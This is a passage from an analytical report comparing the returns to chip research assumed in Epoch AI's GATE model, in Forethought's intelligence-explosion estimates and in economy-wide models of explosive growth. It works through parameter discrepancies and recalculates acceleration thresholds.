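The best argument for the discount is that GATE allows research spending to grow far more suddenly than it did in the past. In Davidson's data, spending rose slowly enough for universities and companies to train more engineers. If the planner raises spending tenfold in one year, the number of people who can design chips or develop manufacturing processes is nearly fixed, so firms bid up their salaries. With an elasticity of 0.35, ten times the money buys 2.2 times the labour at about 4.5 times the price. The historical return was estimated from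 data without a surge of this size, so a model that permits one needs some allowance for it.

This is a good reason for a low λ, but not for the φ that Epoch AI pairs with it. A shortage of engineers eases as people train or move from other fields, whereas a lower ratio of λ to φ reduces long-run chip progress even when spending grows slowly. Epoch AI could have combined a weak response to a surge in spending with Davidson's long-run return by setting φ to 0.14/5.2, or about 0.027, instead of 0.4/5.2.

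Even if 0.35 is treated as the permanent relation between dollars and researchers, the calculation should start from a return to researchers. With spending growing at 5% a year and real salaries at 2%, a return of 5.2 per doubling of dollars is equivalent to about 8.7 per doubling of researchers. Multiplying 8.7 by 0.35 gives a return of about 3.0 for dollars, so 1.8 is still too low.

The discount is harder to defend once AI does the research. Digital researchers need computation instead of salaries, and the planner in GATE already pays a cost for expanding computation quickly. Scarce laboratories and test equipment might justify some discount, but Epoch AI attributes the 0.35 to labour and prices, and the value stays the same after full automation.

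### The documentation keeps 5.2

Epoch AI's documentation gives different defaults from the technical paper. It lists the ratio λ/φ as a separate parameter with a value of 5.2, and gives λ as 0.14, so φ must be 0.027. The documentation is undated and refers readers to the technical paper for details without mentioning the discrepancy, so it is unclear whether Epoch AI revised the values or published two inconsistent sets at once. Because the documentation accompanies the website where visitors run GATE, the published simulations may well use 5.2.

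This makes the 1.8 look more like an oversight than a considered estimate. The technical paper is similarly inconsistent about software, giving the default λ as 0.0625 in its table and 0.14 in its text. Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* still lists calibrating GATE with real-world data and fine-tuning its parameters as further work.

The table below shows how much the discrepancy matters by comparing both versions with Davidson's best-guess values. The comparison uses only the law of motion, leaving out the hardware ceiling, research equipment and delays. The last column assumes a fully automated feedback loop in which research rises in proportion to FLOP per dollar. All three effects were calculated for this reference.

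| Version | λ | φ | Return r | Rise in growth rate when research doubles | Fall in growth rate after a 10,000-fold improvement, with constant research | Rise in growth rate after the same improvement in an automated loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATE technical paper | 0.14 | 0.077 | 1.8 | 10% | 51% | 1.8-fold |
| GATE documentation | 0.14 | 0.027 | 5.2 | 10% | 22% | 2.8-fold |
| Davidson | 0.7 | 0.135 | 5.2 | 62% | 71% | About 180-fold |

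Both versions of GATE respond identically to a sudden increase in research because they have the same λ. They diverge only as chips improve and φ begins to matter. Both have returns above 1, the threshold for acceleration, but they accelerate slowly because λ and φ are small. GATE differs much more from Davidson's model, even where both have a return of 5.2. Epoch AI's choice of λ affects the speed of a hardware feedback loop more than its possible error in r does.

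### Three more brakes on hardware progress

As in Davidson's model, hardware gains reach only new chips. GATE's stock of computation, Q, changes according to

yearly change in Q = (spending on new chips × H) − 0.3 × Q

where the spending figure excludes the extra cost of rapid expansion. The 0.3 means that 30% of the existing computation disappears each year through wear and failure. Epoch AI bases it on the Titan supercomputer, whose 18,688 GPUs lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. Suppose FLOP per dollar doubles overnight while spending on chips stays constant and the stock had previously been stable. The world's computation is then only 26% higher after a year, and takes 2.3 years to get halfway to its new level.

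In a review that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub praises GATE's choice to limit hardware gains to new chips as realistic and important for how investment unfolds.

Rapid expansion also raises costs steeply. If x is the computation added in a year, as a share of the existing stock, the planner pays this multiple of the ordinary price:

((1 + 2x)^4 − 1) / (8x)

The 2 is an adjustment time in years, which Epoch AI takes from a study of 635 chip factory projects that typically took 1.6 to 2.2 years to begin production. The fourth power reflects a judgement that chip production is much harder to expand than ordinary capital, for which GATE uses a square. In a single year, adding as much computation as the world already has (x = 1) costs ten times the ordinary price.

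Because the formula counts operations rather than chips, it also reduces the benefit of hardware research. Suppose the planner is already adding as much computation each year as it has in stock, and FLOP per dollar doubles. With the same budget, the planner can add only 28% more computation that year, according to a calculation made for this report. This reduction seems too large for better designs that existing factories can produce, because those factories don't need to expand. It is more reasonable for designs that need new production lines.

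The hardware ceiling slows research itself. GATE multiplies the growth rate from the law of motion by a taper:

(log H_max − log H) / (log H_max − log H_0)

H_max is the ceiling and H_0 is the starting level. The taper equals 1 at the start and falls to 0 at the ceiling. With the ceiling five orders of magnitude above the starting level, each tenfold improvement removes another fifth of the original growth rate, so the slowdown begins immediately instead of only near the physical limit.

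The next table, also calculated for this reference, shows how the taper and φ together slow progress if research spending stays at $100 billion a year.

| Improvement in FLOP per dollar | Taper | Yearly growth with r = 1.8 | Yearly growth with r = 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| 10-fold | 0.8 | 18% | 21% |
| 100-fold | 0.6 | 12% | 15% |
| 1,000-fold | 0.4 | 6.5% | 9.1% |
| 10,000-fold | 0.2 | 2.7% | 4.3% |

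The taper has a larger effect than the choice between the two returns. Extra spending can do little to offset it, because λ is so low. Once chips are 1,000 times better, compensating for the taper alone would take about 700 times the initial research budget, or $70 trillion a year, compared with world output of $110 trillion at the start of the simulation.

### What Epoch AI found

Despite these constraints, GATE predicts a very large economic expansion. Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* reports that investment in computation may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level when the announcement was made, and that growth during automation reaches 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year. The model's planner invests before AI produces much because automating most human work is very valuable later.

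The announcement also says that even with "modest" returns to hardware and software research, the world can assemble enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. Epoch AI doesn't say which values count as modest. The result depends on GATE's assumption that AI can eventually do every task, given enough effective compute.

A rough tally made for this report suggests that the result might hold even with low hardware returns, because the planner has several ways to make up for weak hardware research. The largest training run at the start uses 5 × 10^25 operations, and automating every task takes about 10^36.5, a gap of nearly 11 factors of ten. Letting the trained system run for longer on each task covers 2.5 of these, and better algorithms can cover up to 4. Devoting nearly all of the world's AI computation to training covers about 2 more, and a 50-fold rise in spending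 on chips covers up to 1.7. That leaves less than one factor of ten for better chips. In practice, better chips would have to contribute more, because these contributions wouldn't all reach their maximum within 20 years and rapid expansion would consume some of the spending.

Epoch AI's documentation nevertheless lists the returns to hardware and software research among the model's most important parameters, along with the effective compute needed for full automation and the range over which automation takes place. According to the documentation, the returns determine how much it costs to increase effective compute. This is compatible with the claim about modest returns if the returns mainly change when automation happens and how much it costs, and the planner can afford it either way.

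GATE's exact figures deserve little trust. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the planner's best choice for 2025 is to invest $25 trillion in AI, nearly a quarter of world output. OpenAI's Stargate project, by comparison, was a $500 billion commitment. The default simulation also has the world economy growing at 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. Epoch AI says in its guide to the website that GATE's outputs are conditional on the model's assumptions and are not Epoch AI's own forecasts. It also warns that the search for the planner's best choices can go wrong, and advises users to change the settings slightly to see whether a surprising result persists.

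Potlogea and Ho place more weight on the general pattern. Growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, though explosive growth requires automating about 50 to 70%. They add three optional restraints. One reduces the benefit of research spending because developers can't capture all the value they create, another makes investors unsure how much AI can automate, and the third prevents displaced workers from moving to other tasks. With all three, growth is still 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, and becomes explosive around full automation.

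Potlogea and Ho find that the restraint on research by itself barely changes AI investment in 2025, even at a setting of 10, which makes the model divide research spending by ten when calculating its benefit. The low λ probably helps explain this, since a tenfold cut in research reduces the rate of chip progress by only 28%. Much of the planned spending also goes to chips themselves, to which the restraint doesn't apply. Adding investor uncertainty lowers initial AI investment from 24% to about 15% of world output, still far above the actual level.

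### Too fast for its makers, too slow for a reviewer

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had the opposite complaint. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, he says that GATE's "95th percentile" preset was much less aggressive than his own median takeoff, even though the preset combines parameter values from the aggressive end of Epoch AI's estimates. He based his review on about three hours with the paper and a trial of the website.

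Greenblatt couldn't tell which parameters caused the difference and doesn't single out the hardware return. His main objections are to the model's structure. As he understands it, GATE effectively ignores AI that works faster or better than people, and doesn't properly represent how such AI would speed up research. He also asks whether AI could change how quickly the world builds chip factories, or bypass the existing supply chain with new technology.

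A higher return would address only part of this. It would make each research dollar more productive in the long run, but AI would still affect chip research only by making the world richer. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge a similar limitation for software. In GATE, algorithms can improve by several factors of ten in a year only if the entire economy grows at an absurd rate, such as 1,000%. Many AI researchers instead expect AI to transform research first and the wider economy later.

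## Forethought's case that chip research alone could sustain acceleration

In GATE, AI speeds up chip research only by making the world rich enough to pay for more of it. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) suppose instead that AI has already taken over the work of improving AI, and ask whether progress would then keep getting faster. They estimate about a 65% chance that better chips alone would sustain acceleration, and call their numbers very rough. They calculate the returns in Forethought's companion note on acceleration.

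### Better chips and more chips

Davidson and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean very rapid AI progress that results from AI improving AI. They describe three feedback loops that could drive one. In the software loop, AI develops better algorithms and training data. In the chip technology loop, AI does all the thinking that researchers at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML do now, which leads to better chips from the same number of factories. In the chip production loop, robots mine the materials and build and run the factories, which leads to more chips. The last two loops overlap a little, because a better manufacturing process can also let an existing factory make more chips.

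The return to hardware research matters for the chip technology loop, which needs no robots and could therefore start before chip production is automated. Davidson and colleagues still expect AI to take over software research first. Much of the knowledge in chip research passes from master to apprentice outside the AI companies, so it is hard to collect as training data. Chip research tasks are also more varied than software research tasks, and checking the results often takes a physical experiment.

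The chip loop matters most if software research proves too weak to accelerate alone. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D?*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a critique of the software explosion ignores this possibility. It adds that military competition would push governments to automate research in strategic fields, including chip design, before they automated the wider economy.

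### From 5 to "comfortably above 1"

In the longer paper, Davidson and colleagues say that the historical return of about 5 will fall when they count only cognitive work and as chips approach physical limits, without saying by how much. The companion note gives sizes for most of the adjustments, one of which raises the return.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Historical return on all hardware research inputs, from Davidson's earlier report | About 5 |
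| Count only cognitive work, at 60% of inputs | About 3 |
| Add the benefit of training more capable AI on better chips | About 6 |
| Allow for easy improvements running out | About 4 |
| Allow for limits to current chip technology | "Comfortably above 1" |

The first adjustment multiplies 5 by 0.6, giving 3, because AI can supply more thinking but not more laboratories. The 0.6 is an assumption for which the note cites no data. Davidson's takeoff model uses 0.7, which would give 3.5.

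The figure of 3 also looks too low because of a mismatch of units. The note concerns a doubling of the number of researchers, but the 5 is a return on dollars, and some of the growth in spending went to higher pay. If pay makes up 60% of research spending and rises by 2% a year, Davidson's usual assumption, the GPU data imply a return of about 4 for each doubling of researchers with equipment unchanged, according to a calculation made for this reference.

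The upward adjustment is larger than either of the quantified downward adjustments. When FLOP per dollar doubles, the same budget can run twice as many AI researchers and also fund a training run twice as large, which produces better researchers. Davidson has estimated that doubling the size of a training run multiplies an AI's output per operation by two to four. At the lower figure, doubling FLOP per dollar quadruples the research AI can do. That is two doublings instead of one, so the estimate of returns rises from 3 to 6.

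The 6 covers the whole loop, from AI research through better chips and back to AI research, so it is no longer a hardware research return in the sense used in earlier sections. Chips still improve by only 3 doublings. Davidson and colleagues accept that extra computation may not increase intelligence. Without that benefit, their sequence reaches 2 instead of 4 before the last reduction.

Lowering the return from 6 to 4 allows for further decline. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* lists computer hardware among the fields where the same rate of progress now requires substantially more research labour. The one-third cut seems a reasonable projection, since Davidson's own estimates are about 40% lower for 2008–2018 than for 1970–2008.

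The last cut reflects the view of experts who believe that the current way of making chips is approaching fundamental limits. Neither the paper nor the note gives the size of this cut. Starting from 4, it would have to exceed 75% to bring the result below 1 and stop the acceleration, or 50% without the benefit from training. Applying the same steps to GATE's return of 1.8 would give 1.1, 2.2 and then 1.5, and a last cut of one third would be enough to bring the result below 1.

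### The 65% estimate

Davidson and colleagues give no calculation deriving 65% from these returns, and the probability seems low for a return "comfortably above 1". Suppose the final figure were 3, with uncertainty that followed a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale). For there to be a 35% chance of a value below 1, the 90% range would have to run from about 0.03 to 330. A range that wide would be hard to justify from the historical data. The 35% probably includes doubts about the method, such as whether past returns would still apply to chips that no longer resemble today's.

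Forethought gives the software loop, with a return of around 1, about a 50% chance of accelerating by itself, and the chip production loop about an 80% chance. It combines loops by adding their returns. It puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% for software and chips together, and at about 90% for all three loops.

If the software and chip estimates were independent, the chance that at least one loop accelerates would already be 82.5%. A lower figure makes sense because the same facts could weaken both. For example, if most research must wait for experiments, smarter researchers won't help much in either field. These probabilities leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles, and Davidson and colleagues say the overall likelihood is lower.

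### How much of the research AI has to do

Since the 60% is an assumption, it is worth asking how small AI's share could be before acceleration fails. One simple way to combine AI's work with everything else is

R = A^s · X^(1−s)

Here R is research input, A is the work AI does, X is all other input and s is AI's share. The equation is a Cobb–Douglas production function, a standard formula in economics in which a 1% rise in A always raises R by s%. If X stays fixed, acceleration requires s × r > 1, so AI's share must exceed 1/r. This is Davidson's condition for fixed equipment, with s in place of 1 − α.

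The table applies this test to the returns from the earlier sections. It leaves out the benefit from training; including it would halve the required shares. The third column shows the share of the thinking that AI would have to do if thinking makes up 60% of research.

| Return r | Required share of all research input | Required share of cognitive work | s × r if AI does all cognitive work |
|---|---|---|---|
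| 5.2 (Davidson, GPUs) | 19% | 32% | 3.1 |
| 4.3 (Davidson, chips in 2008–2018) | 23% | 39% | 2.6 |
| 1.8 (GATE technical paper) | 55% | 92% | 1.1 |

With either of Davidson's returns, 4.3 or 5.2, people could do more than half of the thinking and the loop would still accelerate. The choice between the two hardly matters here. With GATE's 1.8, AI would have to do nearly all of the thinking. Epoch AI may have adjusted twice for researchers' pay, which would remove almost all of the room for human work.

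### When equipment holds research back

The test is too lenient if research depends heavily on laboratories and trial production. With s at 0.6, the Cobb–Douglas formula implies that a thousand times as much AI work would produce 63 times as much research from the same laboratories. Better analysis can reduce the number of trial runs an engineer needs, but it seems unlikely to replace so many of them.

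Economists call two inputs complements when more of one helps little without more of the other. The CES function in Davidson's takeoff model can represent this through its elasticity of substitution, which is 1 in the Cobb–Douglas case and 0 when inputs only work in fixed proportions. When the elasticity is below 1, AI's effective share of research shrinks as AI does more work, because equipment increasingly limits progress. The loop stops accelerating when that share falls below 1/r.

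The next table, calculated for this reference, starts with cognitive work at 60% of research input and keeps equipment fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research input after unlimited AI work | Growth in cognitive work before a loop with r = 5.2 stops accelerating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | Unlimited | Never stops |
| 0.8 | 39 times the start | About 1,600-fold |
| 0.5 | 2.5 times the start | About 6-fold |

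An elasticity of 0.5 would be a serious problem for Forethought's argument. The sixfold margin is measured from today's human workforce, and AI could exceed it as soon as it took over the research. In Davidson's takeoff model, each AI researcher is about 60 times as productive as a human one, so even a modest number of them would be enough. The note does not discuss complementarity in chip research. Davidson and colleagues say physical experiments are a reason chip research would be automated late, but their estimate of the return accounts for experiments only through the 60% share.

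In practice, equipment would not stay fixed. If it grew at 17% a year, the rate Davidson assumes for chip research after "wake up", research input under strong complementarity would eventually grow at about 17% too. With a return of 5.2, FLOP per dollar would then grow by 88% a year. This is about three times as fast as GPUs have improved recently, but the growth rate would not keep rising.

### Delays between research and computation

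Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a new AI system, the main delay in the software loop, takes about three months. A new chip design can go into production within weeks, but improvements to the manufacturing process take months to integrate into factories. Printing enough chips to make a significant difference takes many more months. As a rough guide, they note that Nvidia's revenue from AI chips has doubled about every 12 months. If the number of chips has grown at the same pace, factories need about a year to print as many as already exist.

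A large improvement shortens this delay, because fewer new chips are needed to match the computing power of the existing stock. If production keeps growing at the same pace, chips twice as good would double the world's AI computing power after about seven months of production, and chips ten times as good would do so in about seven weeks, according to a calculation made for this reference. Developers could also move faster by devoting a larger share of new chips to their biggest training runs.

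A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* objected that improvements at ASML presumably take longer than months, since they often require new factories. The reply was "Agreed!" In an appendix, Davidson and colleagues do separate chip design, which can reach production quickly, from ASML's work on the machines that print chips, which must first be built and installed. Basic materials science can take longer still.

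Forethought argues that the slow parts of chip research need not hold back the whole loop, partly because they contribute less to progress. This is plausible for basic materials science, but less so for ASML's research, which Forethought names as one of the larger drivers. The historical return of about 5 reflects combined progress from design, new machines and new materials. A loop that relied only on quick design changes would have the shorter delay, but probably not the full return.

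Faster research could reduce the delays. In the fastest scenario that Davidson and colleagues find fairly plausible, a software explosion over several months produces AI that finds quicker ways to build and equip factories before the chip loops begin. In their most gradual scenario, software and chip research are too weak to drive acceleration, even together, so progress begins at roughly its 2020–2024 pace and speeds up only as robots expand chip production.

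### How much room is left

Davidson and colleagues estimate that chip technology could improve about 100-fold within the current paradigm, and about a million-fold in total if it approached Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that physics requires to erase one bit of information. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might go further. They estimate, with wide uncertainty, that software could improve a trillion-fold.

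These limits restrict how much progress better chips alone could produce. Davidson and colleagues define accelerating progress as a series of steps in capability, each about as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and each faster than the last. In recent years, a step of that size has taken about 1,000 times more effective compute. The 100-fold improvement in chips possible within the current paradigm would supply only two thirds of a step, however high the return. A million-fold improvement would supply two steps.

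A high return would also use up this room for improvement with little research. At a constant return of 5.2, a 100-fold improvement requires cumulative research to grow 2.4-fold, and a million-fold improvement requires it to grow 14-fold. At a return of 1.8, the same improvements require new research equal to about 12 times and 2,000 times all the research done so far.

How much progress accelerates before it reaches its limits depends on λ and φ separately. The next table shows the growth rate of FLOP per dollar as a multiple of its rate at the start of the automated loop. These calculations, made for this reference, assume that AI supplies 60% of research input in a Cobb–Douglas mix and that the other inputs stay fixed. They leave out delays, the benefit from training and any slowdown near the limits.

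| Exponents | After a 100-fold improvement | After a million-fold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson (r = 5.2) | 3.7 times | 51 times |
| GATE documentation (r = 5.2) | 1.3 times | 2.2 times |
| GATE technical paper (r = 1.8) | 1.03 times | 1.1 times |

All three versions pass Forethought's test for acceleration, but only Davidson's exponents produce a large speed-up. With the exponents from GATE's technical paper, the acceleration would be too small to notice.

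The limits may be too strict because they concern operations per joule, while the return concerns operations per dollar. The same LessWrong reader pointed out that the cost of chips currently constrains AI more than energy does, so cheaper manufacturing might add a few more factors of ten. The authors agreed that chip technology can improve in ways that don't save energy, but stood by their estimate of the total room for improvement across chip technology and chip production. Unless a new paradigm replaced today's chips within those two years, cheaper manufacturing would have to supply much of the 10,000-fold rise in FLOP per dollar in Davidson's updated takeoff scenario.

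## What explosive-growth analyses assume about research returns

Most analyses of explosive growth use a research return for the whole economy rather than one for chips. That return is about 0.32, a sixteenth of Davidson's figure for graphics chips. If AI did only chip research, progress would slow down with a return that low. These analyses still predict that growth would accelerate once AI could do all human work, because AI would then expand ordinary production as well as research.

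### Why a return below 1 can be enough

The simplest version of the argument comes from Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, a review of the arguments for and against. They write world output, Y, as

Y = A · K^β

Here A is the general level of technology, which economists measure as the output from a given set of inputs. K is everything that investment can increase. Today that means machines and buildings, but once AI can replace workers, it also includes the computers that run AI. A follows the same law of motion as chips do in GATE, with A in place of FLOP per dollar.

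Suppose first that β is 1, so that doubling K doubles output. Economists defend this with the "replication argument": if someone built a second copy of every factory and staffed it the same way, the world would make twice as much. Both copies can use the same ideas, so technology doesn't have to improve. If people invest a fixed share s of output and nothing wears out, then

growth rate of K = s · Y / K = s · A

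With fixed technology, the economy grows at a steady rate. If technology becomes twice as good, the economy grows twice as fast from then on. A growing economy also spends more on research, so with any positive return to research, technology keeps improving and growth accelerates. This doesn't happen today because investment can't produce more human workers, and adding machines for the same number of workers raises output less and less.

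Land makes acceleration harder, as does any other input that investment can't increase, such as the yearly supply of sunlight. If fixed inputs account for a share w of production, β falls to 1 − w, and the growth rate of K becomes s · A · K^(−w). Every 1% added to K now lowers the growth rate by w%, unless technology improves by w% to make up for it. If research spending grows in line with output and capital, a 1% rise in K goes with a rise of r% in A. Growth therefore accelerates if

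r > w

Erdil and Besiroglu write the condition for explosive growth as λ/φ + β > 1. They set r = λ/φ at 0.32, Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the American economy, so the condition holds when β is above 0.68.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses the same estimate in a range of growth models and usually gives land a share of 10%. The highest share he mentions is a third, which the economist Michael Kremer based on sharecropping contracts. With that share, a return of 0.32 would be just too low for growth to accelerate, but the figure describes farming. In versions where research also needs land, the return r must exceed w/(1 − w), where w is land's share, so 0.32 is enough only if land's share is below about 24%. With land at 10%, the return could fall to 0.11 before growth stopped accelerating.

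Davidson finds support for the mechanism in history. For thousands of years, more output meant more people, who had more ideas, and growth rose from about 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE to 3% in the early twentieth century. After about 1880, people in rich countries had fewer children as they grew richer, so labour stopped growing with output, and growth in income per person settled at about 2% a year. In the models Davidson examines, growth accelerates when labour grows with output but not when labour grows independently. Lowering the return from 2 to 1/3 doesn't change this pattern, so the models don't support the alternative explanation that growth stopped accelerating because ideas became harder to find. Davidson warns that data from before about 1500 are very uncertain, so early growth may not have accelerated as smoothly as the models imply.

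### When AI does only part of the work

The low threshold depends on AI taking over nearly all production. Davidson also extends a model by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues in which capital, including AI, accounts for a share a of production and a share b of research. Human labour and land account for the rest. In the notation used here, growth accelerates if

r > (1 − a) / b

| What capital and AI account for | a | b | Return needed |
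|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of production and research, as in recent data | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 75% of both | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| All research, no production | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Everything except a 10% share for land | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.11 |

If research returns are about a third, capital's share must exceed roughly 75% in both production and research for growth to become explosive. In 2021, Davidson thought this was unlikely within a couple of decades but possible by 2100.

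The third row shows why automating research alone may not be enough. People still do all the production, so output grows only as fast as technology and the number of workers allow. The threshold is then 1, as it is for chips in the simplest automated loop, and 0.32 is far below it. Automating production alone is enough in the model with constant returns, because human researchers would keep improving technology and each improvement would raise the growth rate. Trammell and Korinek's review of the economic literature similarly finds that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, whereas automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it on its own.

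### Why the economy's return is so much lower than the chip return

Bloom and colleagues estimated returns for both the American economy and computer hardware. In the older notation, which Davidson uses, φ is −2.1 for the economy and 0.8 for hardware. This means that each doubling of cumulative research doubles productivity 0.32 times in the economy and 5 times in hardware. Cumulative research therefore has to grow 8.6-fold to double the productivity of the whole economy, but only by 15% to double that of hardware. If research grew at 4% a year, the economy's technology would improve by 1.3% a year and hardware by 20%.

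The return of 5 is for FLOP per dollar, a measure of one product that engineers improved for decades mainly by making the same component smaller. The return of 0.32 is for productivity across the whole economy, which averages chips with haircuts, housing, hospital care and everything else people buy, weighted by spending. Few of these have had nearly as much room for improvement as the transistor. Some research also goes into new products and better quality, which productivity statistics capture poorly. The lower return therefore doesn't show that chip research has become unproductive, and the higher one is weak evidence of how fast an economy can grow.

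If the chip return applied to total output, research growth of 4% a year would imply, absurdly, that the world economy is already growing at 20%. Chips don't have this effect because they are a small part of costs. Davidson's later figure for chip revenue, $550 billion a year, is less than 1% of world output. If an input makes up 1% of costs and its productivity grows 28% a year, as FLOP per dollar did for GPUs, it adds only about 0.3 percentage points to economic growth.

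Computing's contribution to growth can also shrink as computing improves. In Davidson's example, machines make bread and cheese almost instantly, but a person still assembles the sandwiches, so that person's speed limits how many get made. Similarly, as farming became far more productive, its share of the economy fell, so further gains in farming now barely affect total growth. According to a calculation made for this report, if computing starts at 1% of costs and the elasticity of substitution between computing and everything else is 0.5, infinitely cheap computing would raise output by only 1%.

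The historical record is consistent with this. By Davidson's estimates, FLOP per dollar rose about a hundred-billion-fold between 1970 and 2018, while income per person in the richest countries kept growing at about 2% a year or a little less.

AI could raise the share of production that depends on computing. If AI workers could replace people, better chips would affect the 60 to 70% of costs that now go to labour. How much chips matter for output would then depend on the extent of automation, because the return on chip research describes only how fast chips improve.

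### The "search limits" objection

Aghion and colleagues raise the objection most relevant to these returns, which is that growth can slow as good ideas run out, even if AI does all the research. In the economy they consider, people still make the goods, as in the third row of the table. Growth there accelerates only if the return is above 1, and the estimate for the whole economy is less than a third of that.

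Davidson agrees that this could happen but gives several reasons to expect explosive growth anyway. One is that the amount of research would rise quickly while AI was taking it over, which would speed up growth for a time. Davidson is most convinced by another reason, that working out how to automate a task is itself research. AI that could do all research would probably find ways to automate production too, and then almost any positive return to research would be enough for explosive growth.

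That reply seems right about the direction, but research only covers designing the robots. Building billions of them takes factories, materials and time. The objection would still hold until they were built, and it could hold permanently for work that people want other people to do. Davidson argues that a shortage of human carers, for example, could take a long time to limit growth if carers started out as a small part of the economy.

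In another reply, Davidson uses the chip return to argue that even if ideas run out quickly in the economy as a whole, they may not in the fields that determine how many AI systems a dollar can run. He cites the φ of 0.8 for hardware and a φ of 0.85, or a return of 6.7, for machine learning software. With returns above 1 in these fields, the number of AI researchers could grow faster and faster. That much additional research could then accelerate technology everywhere, despite the low return outside computing. Davidson says the figures show only that a low return for the whole economy doesn't rule this out, not that it is likely.

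This is the one part of the 2021 analysis that would fail if hardware and software returns were both low. The software figure already looks too high, since Davidson's later best guess is 1.25. Physical limits also restrict how much growth better chips could produce in the rest of the economy. Forethought estimates that chips could improve 100-fold within the current paradigm. If they did, and total research on everything else rose in proportion, a return of 0.32 would make general technology about 4.4 times better, enough for less than six years of 30% annual growth. A million-fold improvement in chips would make technology about 85 times better, enough for about 17 years. These calculations, made for this report, leave out better algorithms and larger research budgets, both of which would add to the total.

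### Models with several research fields

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an "innovation network" in which progress and automation in one field make research in others more productive. Each field has its own diminishing returns. This structure lets the model represent a chain in which chips improve AI and AI then improves everything else, which a single return for the whole economy can't represent.

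Two feedback loops counteract those diminishing returns. In the technological loop, a better chip or algorithm helps researchers in other fields, and their results help other research in turn. In the economic loop, new technology raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are stronger than the diminishing returns.

A smaller network with only chips and software, set up for this report, shows how the technological loop works. If spending on AI stays constant, better chips and better software both increase the amount of research AI can do. A single field accelerates if AI's share of its research multiplied by its return exceeds 1, as in the earlier test for chips. With two fields the products add up, so the condition is

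(share of chip research × chip return) + (share of software research × software return) > 1

Forethought's note, which draws on earlier work by Halperin and Houlden, combines feedback loops by adding their returns, each weighted by the share of that field's research that AI does. Progress accelerates if the total exceeds 1, so a field can matter even when AI has automated very little of it. If AI does all software research and the software return is 0.8, the lower end of Davidson's range, software can't accelerate by itself. If AI also does 5% of chip research, a chip return of 5.2 adds 0.26 and brings the total to 1.06, which is enough for progress to accelerate. With GATE's chip return of 1.8, the total is only 0.89, which is too low.

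Davidson and colleagues get a similar result on a larger scale in a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. Fully automating software research, with 5% automation in other fields, leads to a singularity within six years. A singularity here is the point at which the equations make growth infinite, so the six-year figure is better read as a measure of how sharply growth speeds up than as a forecast. They also find that the result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. This condition is hard to meet in chip research, because some of the remaining tasks are trial production runs.

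Forethought's chip production loop belongs with the economy-wide analyses. Doubling the number of robots doubles the rate at which they can build new robots and factories, and any improvement in robot technology raises that rate further. Forethought calls the return for this loop "robustly" above 1 and cites both Davidson's 2021 report and Erdil and Besiroglu. But this return includes the robots' production as well as research discoveries, so it should not be compared with the 5 for chips. In the notation used here it is 1 + r − w, so even a low research return of 0.32, with a land share of 10%, gives 1.22.

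GATE is one of the few other models that combine a separate hardware field with a whole economy, and it uses the two inconsistent returns described earlier. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, from September 2026, lists separate fields for software, hardware and data as a future extension. It also leaves to future work estimating whether real economies meet the condition for acceleration when economic feedback loops are included.

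### What a low chip return would change

The economy-wide prediction of acceleration doesn't need chips to improve. To see this, give chips their own return, r_c, alongside the return r for all other technology, and let v be the share of production that AI workers account for. If research spending in both fields grows in line with output, the condition for acceleration becomes

r + v · r_c > w

If the chip return is zero, this reduces to the original condition, r > w, which still holds when r is 0.32 and the land share w is 10%. With v at 0.7, a chip return of 1.8 adds 1.26 to the left side and a return of 5.2 adds 3.6, both far more than the condition requires. The addition is temporary because chips eventually reach physical limits, and it slightly double-counts progress already included in the estimate for the whole economy.

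Erdil and Besiroglu also have a second model in which no technology improves at all. Output depends on workers, human or artificial, and on machines, and people invest in more AI workers and more machines. Growth exceeds 30% a year if the computing needed for one AI worker costs no more than

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is again the share of output that people invest. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that a dollar's worth of hardware performs 2 × 10^18 operations a year, and that AI will need about as much computation as the human brain. They put the brain at 10^15 operations a second, or about 3 × 10^22 a year. An AI worker would then need $15,000 of hardware, and investing 20% of output would be enough. Western countries have often saved that much, and several East Asian countries have saved considerably more.

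This model uses a price for computing but no research return. The growth rate is high but constant. In the underlying equations, it is proportional to s divided by the 0.7th power of the cost of an AI worker. By this report's calculation, doubling FLOP per dollar would therefore raise the growth rate from 30% to about 49%.

The result is less certain than the small investment share suggests, because it depends on how fast equipment wears out. Erdil and Besiroglu assume a rate much lower than the 30% a year that GATE uses for AI chips. If AI workers' hardware wore out at 30% a year and other machines barely wore out, the required investment share would rise from 20% to about 32%, according to a calculation made for this reference.

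It also matters whether AI can match the brain's efficiency. If an AI worker needed 100 times as much computation, it would cost $1.5 million, and even investing all output wouldn't produce 30% growth. Better chips could close that gap, and how long that takes depends on the return on chip research. With research spending growing at 5% a year, a return of 5.2 would make chips 100 times better in about 18 years, whereas a return of 1.8 would take about 51. Better software could shorten either wait. A low return on chip research therefore wouldn't undermine the case for eventual explosive growth, but it could delay that growth by decades.

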